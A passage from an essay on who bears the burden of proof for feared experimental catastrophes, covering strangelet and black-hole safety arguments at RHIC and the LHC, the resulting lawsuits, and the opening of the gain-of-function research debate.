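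Bethe is probably right about the estimate, but Compton was still willing to accept a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which meant some 7,000 expected deaths in a world of about 2.4 billion people. That may have been defensible in a world war. But the project was secret, so there were no objectors, and the people who wanted to test the bomb carried the burden of proof, chose the standard and decided whether they had met it.

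### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The public dispute over colliders began in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. In *Scientific American*, the physicist Frank Wilczek had mentioned strangelets, the planet-converting particles in Posner's calculation. He called a disaster "not plausible", but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the comment brought a surge of questions from the media.

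Brookhaven asked four physicists to review the danger: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, covers three possible disasters. They quickly dismissed black holes because, even if all the energy of a collision were packed into the smallest plausible volume, gravity would be too weak to form one by a factor of 10²².

Another fear was that empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state. A violent enough collision could then start a transition to a lower one, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The panel answered this with a natural-analogue argument, which holds that the same process has already happened many times in nature without disaster. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, sometimes collide with each other. The panel estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable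 collisions between iron nuclei have taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

Strangelets took up most of the report. For one to destroy the Earth, four things would have to be true:

- Strange matter, which contains a third type of quark besides the two in ordinary nuclei, is stable in bulk.
- Very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm.
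- A collision between heavy nuclei can make such a lump.
- The lump has a negative charge, since a positive one would repel nuclei instead of absorbing them.

The panel thought each of these unlikely. It also used the Moon as a natural analogue, since the Moon has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Cosmic-ray iron has struck iron in the lunar surface about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an older Brookhaven machine, and less often at higher energies, without destroying the Moon.

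Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), at CERN, noticed a weakness in the comparison with the Moon, which they described in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet it created would continue forward at close to the speed of light and would probably break up before it could stop. But RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet created there could emerge almost at rest.

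They found a natural version of a head-on collision in space, where cosmic rays of similar energy occasionally meet from opposite directions. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars. A star converted to strange matter would release at least as much energy as a supernova, and astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. They calculated from this that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or two in a billion per year of running RHIC. They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

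Others then pointed out that this argument had a loophole too, since a strangelet might decay too soon to end up in a new star but still live long enough to do damage on Earth. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged the loophole but were not worried. They said they ultimately relied on the physics, and a gap in the astronomical evidence does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely to exist.

### Kent on how safe is safe enough

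In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent examined how the strangelet bounds could fail. In his 2003 paper, he asked whether the bounds would be good enough even if correct.

He first points out that a risk of two in a billion per year adds up to one expected catastrophe over 500 million years. A collider that only just met the bound would therefore be more likely than not to destroy the Earth in the period that Dar and colleagues called safe.

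Over RHIC's planned ten years, the same bound is two in 100 million. Multiplying that by the six billion people then alive gives 120 expected deaths. The most cautious of the Brookhaven panel's revised bounds, one in 100,000, gives 60,000. Kent argues that no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number. Alvaro De Rújula told New Scientist that multiplying the probability by the world's population was "absurd".

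Kent accepts that the true risk may be zero, since a bound is only an upper limit. But he thinks anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk were as high as the bound. This effectively puts the burden of proof on the proponent, because any risk the evidence doesn't rule out counts against the experiment.

Kent based his standard of proof on British rules for nuclear waste, which called for continued efforts to reduce any yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaling this up from five deaths to six billion gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or about 10⁻²² if future generations count equally. People at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser "asteroid test", under which a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, roughly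 one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die naturally.

Kent's strictest limits are hard to accept as they stand, because they leave out the benefits of the research, which the break-even calculation includes. He partly concedes this. But he was right to criticize how the physicists described their bounds. The first version of the Brookhaven report said that a bound as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The panel responded to Kent's complaint by removing such remarks and declining to say what risk would be acceptable.

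So the panel no longer offered a standard of proof, and nobody else supplied one. Kent understood that the US government had based its authorisation of RHIC partly on the original report, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still linked to that version. He wanted experts with no stake in any future experiment to help agree acceptable risk limits well before it began.

### Why the LHC should not make lasting black holes

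The next machine, CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), was designed to collide protons with a combined energy of 14 teraelectronvolts (TeV), about the energy of two mosquitoes flying into each other, but concentrated in a far smaller space. This time most of the concern was about black holes.

CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) begins its safety argument about black holes with the weakness of gravity. Under Einstein's general relativity, gravity between two protons is much too weak for the LHC to make a black hole. But if space has extra dimensions too small for anyone to have noticed, gravity might become far stronger at very short distances, and in some theories the LHC would have enough energy to make tiny black holes. Physicists found this idea exciting, but most thought it somewhat unlikely.

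Any tiny black hole should also vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes emit radiation and lose mass, and that small ones do so fastest. One made at the LHC should last around 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Nobody had observed this radiation. Hawking's original derivation used assumptions that now look wrong, but physicists have since reached the same result in several other ways. A more general argument from quantum mechanics also points to rapid decay. If two quarks can combine to make a black hole, nothing prevents it from turning back into ordinary particles.

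CERN's 2003 safety report relied on black holes evaporating, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). But physicists had suggested in 2001 that colliders could be used to test Hawking's theory that black holes evaporate. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that critics began asking whether it was reasonable to assume something the experiment might test.

### Cosmic rays and the problem of speed

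The natural-analogue argument doesn't depend on Hawking being right. When a cosmic-ray proton with an energy of 10¹⁷ electronvolts strikes a proton at rest, the collision is as violent as one in the LHC, and some cosmic rays have a thousand times that energy. Ellis and colleagues estimate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays above the LHC's energy have hit the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions in total were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors. On these figures, cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth and a billion times on the Sun.

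This argument completely rules out some dangers, such as a bubble of lower-energy space, which would be just as destructive whatever its speed when it formed. For black holes, speed matters in the same way as for strangelets. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be travelling at nearly the speed of light and might pass through the Earth without stopping. Most of those made by the LHC would also escape, but a few might be slower than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres per second and remain trapped by its gravity.

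Whether a fast black hole stops depends largely on its electric charge. Most would start out charged, because quarks carry charge, and electrical forces would slow them as they passed through matter. Charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV would stop in the Earth, and heavier ones would stop in the Sun. If these black holes were dangerous, neither body should have survived.

That leaves black holes that are stable and neutral. To become neutral, a charged black hole would have to shed its charge by creating pairs of particles near its surface. This process depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so it would be strange for one to occur without the other. Still, nobody had strictly ruled that out, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun is not evidence against neutral black holes that would fly straight through them.

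### White dwarfs and neutron stars

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, tried to close this gap. They calculated what would happen if the black holes were electrically neutral and did not evaporate as Hawking predicted. They assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remnants of dead stars, which can stop particles that would pass through a planet.

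A new black hole would be smaller than an atomic nucleus. It could grow only by capturing matter that came very close, so its growth would depend on how far the strong, extra-dimensional gravity reached. The results vary with the number of dimensions, counting time as one:

| Dimensions | Growth time in the Earth | Growth time in a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (worst case) | About 300,000 years | Possibly only years (white dwarf) |
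| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | A few thousand years at most (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | Less than 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | About 10 million years (neutron star) |

With seven or more dimensions, the black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable, within about five billion years. With five or six, the calculation for the Earth does not rule out danger, so the safety argument depends on evidence from stars.

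In other theories, the extra dimensions are strongly curved, and the argument depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take billions of years to grow in the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs. These ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls within at least one.

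A white dwarf packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a body about the size of the Earth, which makes it dense enough to stop a neutral black hole in all the cases where the Earth would be in danger. But a strong magnetic field would reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano needed heavy white dwarfs with weak fields, and they list eight. Four are about 100 to 150 million years old, and the others are at least a billion. The older group includes WD 1236-495, with 1.1 times the Sun's mass, and WD 2159-754, which is about 2.5 billion years old (though one measurement suggested a lower mass for it). Even if all high-energy cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which make fewer black holes than protons do, a suitable white dwarf would have trapped thousands of black holes in ten million years.

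A black hole would grow roughly 19,000 times faster in a white dwarf than in the Earth during the stage that takes longest. So a white dwarf that has lasted a billion years is strong evidence that the Earth would outlast the Sun.

Neutron stars are far denser and would stop a black hole almost immediately, but their magnetic fields are strong enough to keep out most cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays would hit the ordinary star, and neutral black holes made there could fly into the neutron star unaffected by its field. High-energy neutrinos, which have no charge, should also get through. These arguments are less secure than the one from white dwarfs because they depend on either enough protons among the cosmic rays or a stream of neutrinos that nobody had yet detected. This matters less because they mainly cover the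 cases with eight or more dimensions, where the Earth would be safe anyway.

This is a much better natural-analogue argument than observing that the Earth still exists. Giddings and Mangano identified how the natural experiment differed from the artificial one, then found a place where the difference didn't matter. They could also ignore most of what is unknown about black holes, because a black hole would have to attract matter from well beyond its surface to grow large, and physicists understand how matter behaves at those distances.

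### Who reviewed the LHC

CERN's management commissioned both of the laboratory's safety reports. It said that independent experts had written the 2003 report. For the 2008 review it chose five physicists: John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann of CERN's own theory division, and Igor Tkachev of the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. Mangano had just helped to write an argument that the review assessed.

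The safety claims also became stronger at each stage of review, although the evidence was the same. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", whereas the review said that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the laboratory's governing council, then endorsed the review and, *The Black Hole Case* reports, called it "proof" based only on experimental facts and firmly established theory.

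The reviews included no citizens' board like the one that had judged Harvard's laboratory. A lay board could hardly have checked how fast black holes grow inside a white dwarf, but it could have considered how small the risk should be, which is not a physics question. CERN published the detailed calculations so outside physicists could look for mistakes, which partly made up for the reviews' lack of independence.

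### Plaga's slow-burning black hole

Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never evaporate. Rainer Plaga, a physicist based in Bonn, proposed an intermediate case in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), based on a published model in which small black holes radiate only weakly.

In his example, a black hole trapped in the Earth grows to about a kilogram in a few thousandths of a second. Its radiation strengthens until it pushes matter away as fast as gravity pulls it in. The black hole then stops growing and gives off about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, which is 1,300 times the heat flowing out of the Earth's interior and equivalent to a 12-megaton bomb every second. Inside a white dwarf, the same black hole would be about 10,000 times too faint to notice against the star's ordinary cooling, and would take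 far longer than the star's present age to consume it. The existence of old white dwarfs would therefore not rule out such black holes.

Plaga also questioned whether white dwarfs would stop every kind of black hole. Giddings and Mangano had assumed a minimum black hole mass, below which the standard theory becomes unreliable. Lighter black holes might interact with matter more weakly and escape.

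Giddings and Mangano published a critical comment the same year, and Plaga answered it in an appendix to a later version of his paper. He said that their calculations were sound and that the disagreement came only from their starting assumptions. If so, the issue is how plausible his assumptions are. His scenario needs an extra dimension of the right kind, a non-standard theory of how black holes radiate, and a favourable value for one of that theory's parameters. With the value preferred by the physicists who devised the theory, black holes would last for years only if the extra dimension were almost large enough for experiments to have ruled it out already.

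The scenario therefore looks very unlikely, but Plaga did what a two-step rule requires of an objector. He described a specific way for harm to occur, used the proponents' own equations where he could, and showed which part of their argument would not apply to it. This gave the proponents a definite claim to answer. His objection also showed that the survival of stars rules out only things that would visibly damage stars.

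### When the safety argument is wrong

Plaga was looking for a particular flaw. Ord and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how much to worry about flaws that nobody has found. When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. The argument may fail because of a bad theory, a model that leaves out something important, or a slip in the calculation. Let X be the catastrophe and A be the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

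P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it isn't. Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. This gives:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Making the reported figure smaller hardly changes the result. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example still gives one in a million.

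One in 1,000 is a fair guess for the chance of a serious flaw. One study of biomedical journals estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retraction rates in physics may be lower, but many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts have also made mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, so it yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

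The RHIC safety argument also had a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. They corrected for this effect and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake turned out to be harmless. Evidence from white dwarfs is largely free of the problem, since people would be here to observe the sky whether or not those distant stars had survived.

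A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the danger of error. In the example, if each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe when both fail is still one in 1,000, the contribution from error falls from one in a million to one in a billion, and the total risk is about two in a billion. But arguments often share assumptions. If the second argument failed in one of every 100 cases where the first did, the contribution from error would be one in 100 million, ten times higher than if they were independent.

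For the LHC, the argument that black holes would evaporate rests on quantum theory, while the argument from white dwarfs rests mostly on astronomy and the behaviour of ordinary matter. These are different enough that having both gives real protection. The claim that a stable black hole would keep its charge is less independent, because it relies on much the same quantum principles as evaporation, but this overlap is reassuring. If those principles are wrong, black holes might be stable, but they would probably also stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun shows that charged ones are harmless. For a black hole to be dangerous, the principles would have to fail for evaporation but hold for the loss of charge.

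Ord and colleagues still concluded that the 2008 review should not be the final word. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume a probability that low without a substantive argument.

This seems too strict. Most mistakes in a long calculation change the answer only a little, and an error in the age of a white dwarf would not cause black holes to exist. Even if the whole astronomical argument were wrong, a disaster would still require extra dimensions of a suitable size, a failure of Hawking's theory and some way for the black holes to lose their charge. Those requirements make a probability well below 0.15 per cent easy to defend. But it is reasonable to demand that someone make that case,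 and CERN's reviewers did not try to estimate how likely their argument was to fail.

Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to end the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it, and the two risks cancel out. The formula matters only once someone has described how an activity could cause a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues also recommend ways to catch errors, such as having other people repeat the calculations and appointing a "red team" to argue that the experiment is dangerous.

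### A larger collider

The safety argument would need updating for a more powerful machine. CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider could collide protons at about 100 TeV, seven times the LHC's design energy. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, studied a 100 TeV collider using Giddings and Mangano's general approach and some new astronomical evidence. They ruled out the production of stable, electrically charged black holes. Neutral ones are harder to rule out, as they were for the LHC.

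The comparison with nature is weaker for a 100 TeV collider. To match one of its collisions, a cosmic-ray proton needs about 5 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts, roughly 50 times as much as for the LHC. Such protons are over 2,000 times rarer, by the approximate formula Giddings and Mangano use for the number of cosmic rays at each energy. If the cosmic rays are protons, around 10¹⁹ of these collisions would still have happened in the Earth's history. An iron nucleus shares its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so it would need about 3 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, more than almost any cosmic ray ever observed. The argument from white dwarfs works for the LHC even if every high-energy cosmic ray is iron, but for a 100 TeV collider it would depend on how many are protons or other light nuclei.

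## Collider black holes: the lawsuits

Opponents of the LHC went to court in Hawaii, Switzerland, Germany and Strasbourg, and lost everywhere. Most of the cases ended before a judge had looked at the physics. The courts mainly decided how much an objector has to show before anyone has to answer the objection.

### What a plaintiff has to show

A court needs jurisdiction, which is legal authority over the dispute and the defendant. The plaintiff also needs standing, or a sufficient personal stake. In American federal courts this means an actual or credibly threatened injury that the defendant's conduct causes and that a favourable ruling would probably remedy. The plaintiff carries the burden on both points, so a case can end without the defendant having to show that the collider is safe.

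The court can then consider an injunction, an order to stop the activity. For a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial is over, judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm that might happen in the meantime. A stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Eric Johnson, an American law professor, explains in *The Black Hole Case* that under one version of the test, plaintiffs need only raise "serious questions" if the balance of hardship tips sharply in their favour. The loss of the Earth would outweigh any hardship to the defendant, so the result would depend on whether the plaintiffs' physics raised serious questions. The hearing might come ten days after the defendant received notice.

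Judges have sometimes acted on small probabilities when lives were at stake. In a 1946 case from Kentucky, a railway company sued to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up a mountainside above its track. The trial judge refused to order this, because a landslide would hit a train only by an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed the decision, declaring that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

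Johnson thinks this reasoning fits the black-hole case well. But in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 case about naval sonar, the US Supreme Court required plaintiffs seeking a preliminary injunction to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Read literally, this standard rules out a preliminary injunction against a one-in-a-million catastrophe, however many people it would kill.

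### Sancho v. US Department of Energy

On 21 March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, acting without lawyers, sued in the federal court in Hawaii. They feared that the LHC would create strangelets, black holes or magnetic monopoles (hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole), any of which might destroy the Earth. Since CERN was in Europe, they also sued the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. Winning under the Act would only have paused American involvement while officials wrote the statement.

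The plaintiffs also cited a European policy document on the precautionary principle. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed that part of the case at a hearing on 2 September because the document had no force in American law.

She dismissed the rest on 26 September. The deciding question in her order, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), was whether the American contribution was big enough to count as a major federal action. The agencies had spent $531 million on construction, less than 10 per cent of the total by their own figures, and courts had found similar shares too small in earlier cases. The United States had no vote on CERN's council and no say in running the collider. Wagner and Sancho disputed this at the hearing but offered no substantial written evidence, so Gillmor found that they had not met their "burden of production to establish jurisdiction", which concerned American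 funding and control rather than the danger of black holes.

The agencies had submitted CERN's 2008 safety review, but Gillmor did not assess it. She also left open whether the plaintiffs had standing. She accepted that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" but thought it belonged in politics.

Wagner appealed, and a group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates, filed a brief against him. According to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), the advocacy group that presented the brief, they argued that his claim was speculative and that he had shown no injury particular to himself. The second argument oddly implies that nobody could sue to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone, since the injury would not be particular to any one person.

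The appeals court didn't rely on that argument. In a three-page decision on 24 August 2010, the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges upheld the dismissal for lack of standing. They gave three grounds:

- Wagner had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury.
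- The destruction of the Earth would not result from the American government's failure to write an impact statement, since CERN had built the collider and controlled it.
- A ruling for Wagner would not stop the collider. CERN was not a party to the appeal, because the plaintiffs had never properly served it with the legal papers.

Neither American court ruled on the physics. The Ninth Circuit came closer by calling the fear speculative, but the judges discussed no scientific evidence. They didn't explain how specific a fear must be to count as credible, or whether a weaker threat could suffice if the potential harm were greater. Their decision sets no precedent for later courts.

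### Immunity in Switzerland and an e-mail from Strasbourg

Suing CERN in Switzerland or France was no easier, because its treaties with both countries give it immunity from their courts. A Swiss court dismissed a case in 2008 for that reason. Another opponent brought a case against Austria, a CERN member state, before the European Court of Human Rights and asked for interim measures to halt the start-up. The court refused that August in a brief e-mail that, according to *The Black Hole Case*, gave no reasons.

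### The German Constitutional Court

A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, tried suing her own government. She believed that in the worst case the Earth had less than five years left. She wanted Germany to use its membership of CERN to keep the LHC to energies that older colliders had reached, at least until someone had disproved the danger empirically. This would have required the LHC's proponents to prove it safe by a standard they could not meet, because the only direct test was the experiment she wanted to prevent.

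After two lower courts turned her down, she complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. On 18 February 2010, the court refused to take up the complaint (Bundesverfassungsgericht 2010, case 2 BvR 2502/08). In giving its reasons, it said much more about the burden of proof than either American court did.

The German constitution obliges the state to protect life, and the judges accepted that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. A disaster of apocalyptic proportions must be "practically excluded" according to the current state of science and technology. If such a disaster is an intelligible possibility that scientists are discussing, or that experts cannot completely rule out, the government must take suitable precautions and stop any participation of its own in the activity.

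That standard is demanding, but a complainant must first show coherently that a danger exists at all. The judges found that she had not done so. General distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. A reasonable doubt has to address the evidence against it and, in a field as advanced as physics, be argued at an adequate technical level. She had relied partly on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. She also could not argue that the experiment was dangerous because it might cause the disasters she feared, or demand that the government refute her instead of showing the danger herself.

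However large the feared harm, even the destruction of the Earth, a complainant at this stage must show at least a hypothetically conceivable link between the experiment and the disaster. The judges contrasted this with two earlier nuclear power cases, in which everyone agreed that radioactive material was deadly and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it.

This is the clearest statement of the two-step rule in any of the collider cases, because it specifies at which step the size of the harm counts. The objector must first describe coherently how the harm would happen, however large the harm. Once the objector has done so, a larger harm lowers the probability that calls for action. Someone who only multiplies a vast loss by an invented probability never reaches the second step. Munthe objected that any cut-off for far-fetched threats is arbitrary, but the German judges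 had a practical reason for theirs, since officials could not otherwise tell warnings they ought to investigate from mere prophecies.

The headline of the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) is misleading, because the complainant did not have to prove that the world would end. She failed to meet the burden of production because she was, according to the report, "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

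Rainer Plaga's scenario of a slow-burning black hole, which used a published model, might have done better. But Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also noted that most of the scientists involved considered such scenarios refuted, whereas the minority claimed only that nobody had refuted them. A court that gives much weight to how many scientists hold each view could reject a coherent objection because it is unpopular.

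The second step is also weaker in practice than it sounds. The government, not CERN, has the duty to answer. It must consult the available science and assess the risk, but it may rely on established knowledge, and judges will not replace its assessment with their own. The complainant objected that officials had adopted the majority's view without checking it, but the judges held this objection inadmissible too. They did not decide whether the state's duty covers dangers created by an international organisation.

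A later German ruling did address the safety of the LHC. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes a statement from the justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia that, given CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports, a hazard was impossible according to current science. That goes further than the American decisions, but it relies on the proponent's own reports.

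### Judging the experts instead of the physics

If courts refuse to hear lawsuits over collider black holes, no one can legally challenge a scientific community's judgement that its own experiments are safe, but if they grant an injunction whenever the science is too hard to follow, anyone can stop any sufficiently complicated experiment. Johnson thinks courts can do better than either without deciding who is right about black holes.

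The usual tests for expert evidence don't help much. American judges consider whether other scientists generally accept an expert's theory, but here the critics argue that those scientists have misjudged their own experiment. The scientists would not have gone ahead with it if they had accepted the critics' theory.

Johnson proposes instead that judges estimate how far they can trust the safety assessment. They would examine the stability of the underlying theory, the likelihood of mistakes in the work, and the pressures on the people who did it and their personal interests. Courts know how to question witnesses and obtain internal documents, and disasters often have causes that such methods can uncover. Investigators blamed the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia on NASA's organisational culture as much as on the piece of foam that broke the heat shield.

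This gives mixed results when applied to the LHC. Johnson's best point is about independence. He compares CERN to a drug company that wants to sell a medicine on the word of five employees, who rely on a study by one employee and a scientist about to visit the firm. The comparison is fair, except that one of CERN's five reviewers worked in Moscow. Johnson also found that Giddings and Mangano cited only a single 2007 paper for their observations of five of the eight white dwarfs in their argument. The astronomers had little reason to expect that anyone would use their measurements to judge whether a machine might destroy the Earth. A judge would not need to understand extra dimensions to ask someone to check those measurements.

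Johnson's argument about unstable theory is less convincing. The physicists' main reason for ruling out a black-hole disaster changed twice in nine years. They first said that colliders were too weak to make black holes, then that any black holes would evaporate, and then they pointed to the survival of white dwarfs. Johnson sees these as confident assurances that they later abandoned. But CERN still expected black holes to evaporate, so the white-dwarf argument added to its case for safety, and a judge who only counted the changes would penalise physicists for answering their critics.

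Evidence about culture is also easy to over-read. John Ellis, who helped write CERN's review, once asked an audience there to raise their hands if they thought black holes would be stable, then joked that he was holding a laser. Johnson takes this as a sign that dissent was unwelcome, but it may only have been a joke.

The larger difficulty with Johnson's test is that a poor safety process doesn't make a disaster likely. Many big scientific projects would do badly on the test, since the people who understand such a project tend to know each other and want it to succeed. Johnson thinks a disaster is unlikely and takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the LHC. His test seems better suited to deciding when to order an independent review than when to ban an experiment.

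In *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (2021), Johnson extends the proposal to other research, such as laboratory work on dangerous pathogens, and adds fraud to the list of things to look for. He argues that when uncertainty dominates, generalist judges can make better decisions than specialists, because nobody can calculate the risk rigorously and the remaining evidence is about people and institutions. This is plausible for judging whether a review was independent, but less so for judging whether a theory is sound, which is also on his list.

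*Safeguarding the Far Future* (Arvidsson, 2023), a doctoral thesis in law at City, University of London, develops a similar idea for risks of human extinction. The reviewer, which could be a court or an international agency, would ask whether the existing risk assessment is as reliable as it should be at present, without estimating probabilities or choosing between rival theories. A bad result would not automatically lead to a ban. This avoids some of the problems with injunctions, and an international agency might be able to deal with a body like CERN that national courts cannot reach. However, Arvidsson borrows Johnson's main categories, so the thesis refines his proposal more than it independently supports it.

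### When every expert has a stake

The rules the courts applied can leave nobody with a duty to prove anything. An objector needs a technically competent account of the danger, but most of the people who could write one work in the field and hope to use the machine. Johnson points out that a physicist with doubts gains little by speaking up. If the collider runs safely, the physicist will be ridiculed. If it destroys the Earth, nobody will be left to admit the physicist was right. If the warning stops the collider, nobody will ever know whether the danger was real. CERN had immunity, the American agencies did not control the collider, and the German government could rely on a scientific consensus that CERN's own staff had helped to form. CERN published a detailed safety case, but no court required it to.

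The German judges reply that any other rule would let unfounded fears stop research. Warnings are easy to invent, and Wagner and Sancho could have added a fourth disaster to the three in their complaint. Refuting a warning may take years, and some can't be refuted without doing the experiment. If scientists had to disprove every warning first, opponents could block any project by tailoring a warning to it.

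This is a good defence of the first step. Outsiders could also meet the requirement, though it was hard. Plaga worked outside CERN, and Kent, who had no evident stake in Brookhaven's collider, found real faults in its safety reports.

The reply doesn't justify letting the proponent's own staff judge the answer. A court could keep the German threshold and, once an objector had met it, require an independent review with a fixed deadline. Frivolous complaints would still fail at the start, and a serious one would cause a limited delay. At the LHC, a review might have added little delay, because an electrical fault tore part of the collider from the tunnel floor soon after it was switched on in September 2008, and the repairs put off the first collisions by more than a year.

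## Gain-of-function research

Critics of gain-of-function research can describe coherently how a disaster would happen. A laboratory worker catches a virus that virologists have made more contagious, goes home and starts a pandemic. The German complaint against the LHC failed because the complainant could not give a coherent account of this kind. Laboratory workers sometimes catch the pathogens they study, and new strains of influenza sometimes spread around the world, so the critics met any reasonable burden of production early on. The argument since then has been about how likely such an accident is, how much the research is worth and which side has to prove either.

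In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis commissioned by NIH, Selgelid (2016) applies the term to experiments meant or expected to produce a pathogen that spreads more easily or causes worse disease. Virologists hope these experiments will show which natural strains to watch for and which vaccines to prepare. The dangers are accidental escape and deliberate misuse by someone who steals the pathogen or recreates it from a published paper. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) consider the term too broad because it also covers techniques unrelated to pandemics. They are concerned only with the creation of new microbes that would probably be both virulent and contagious in people, which is a tiny part of infectious disease research.

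### Two ferret experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu that had killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made strains that could travel through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human flu. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, they wanted to find genetic changes that would let the virus spread between mammals, so that health agencies could look for those changes in nature. Fouchier described his strain as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

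In 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, reviewed the two papers before publication. It asked for versions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair explained that the possible harm from full publication outweighed the benefits. The board later approved revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

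According to the National Academies, Harvey Fineberg told the 2014 symposium on gain-of-function research that the burden of proof in this first dispute had clearly been on the board. Nobody had to justify the experiments, which were already over. A review at that stage might keep a method from people who would misuse it, but it comes too late to prevent an accident with a virus that has already been made.

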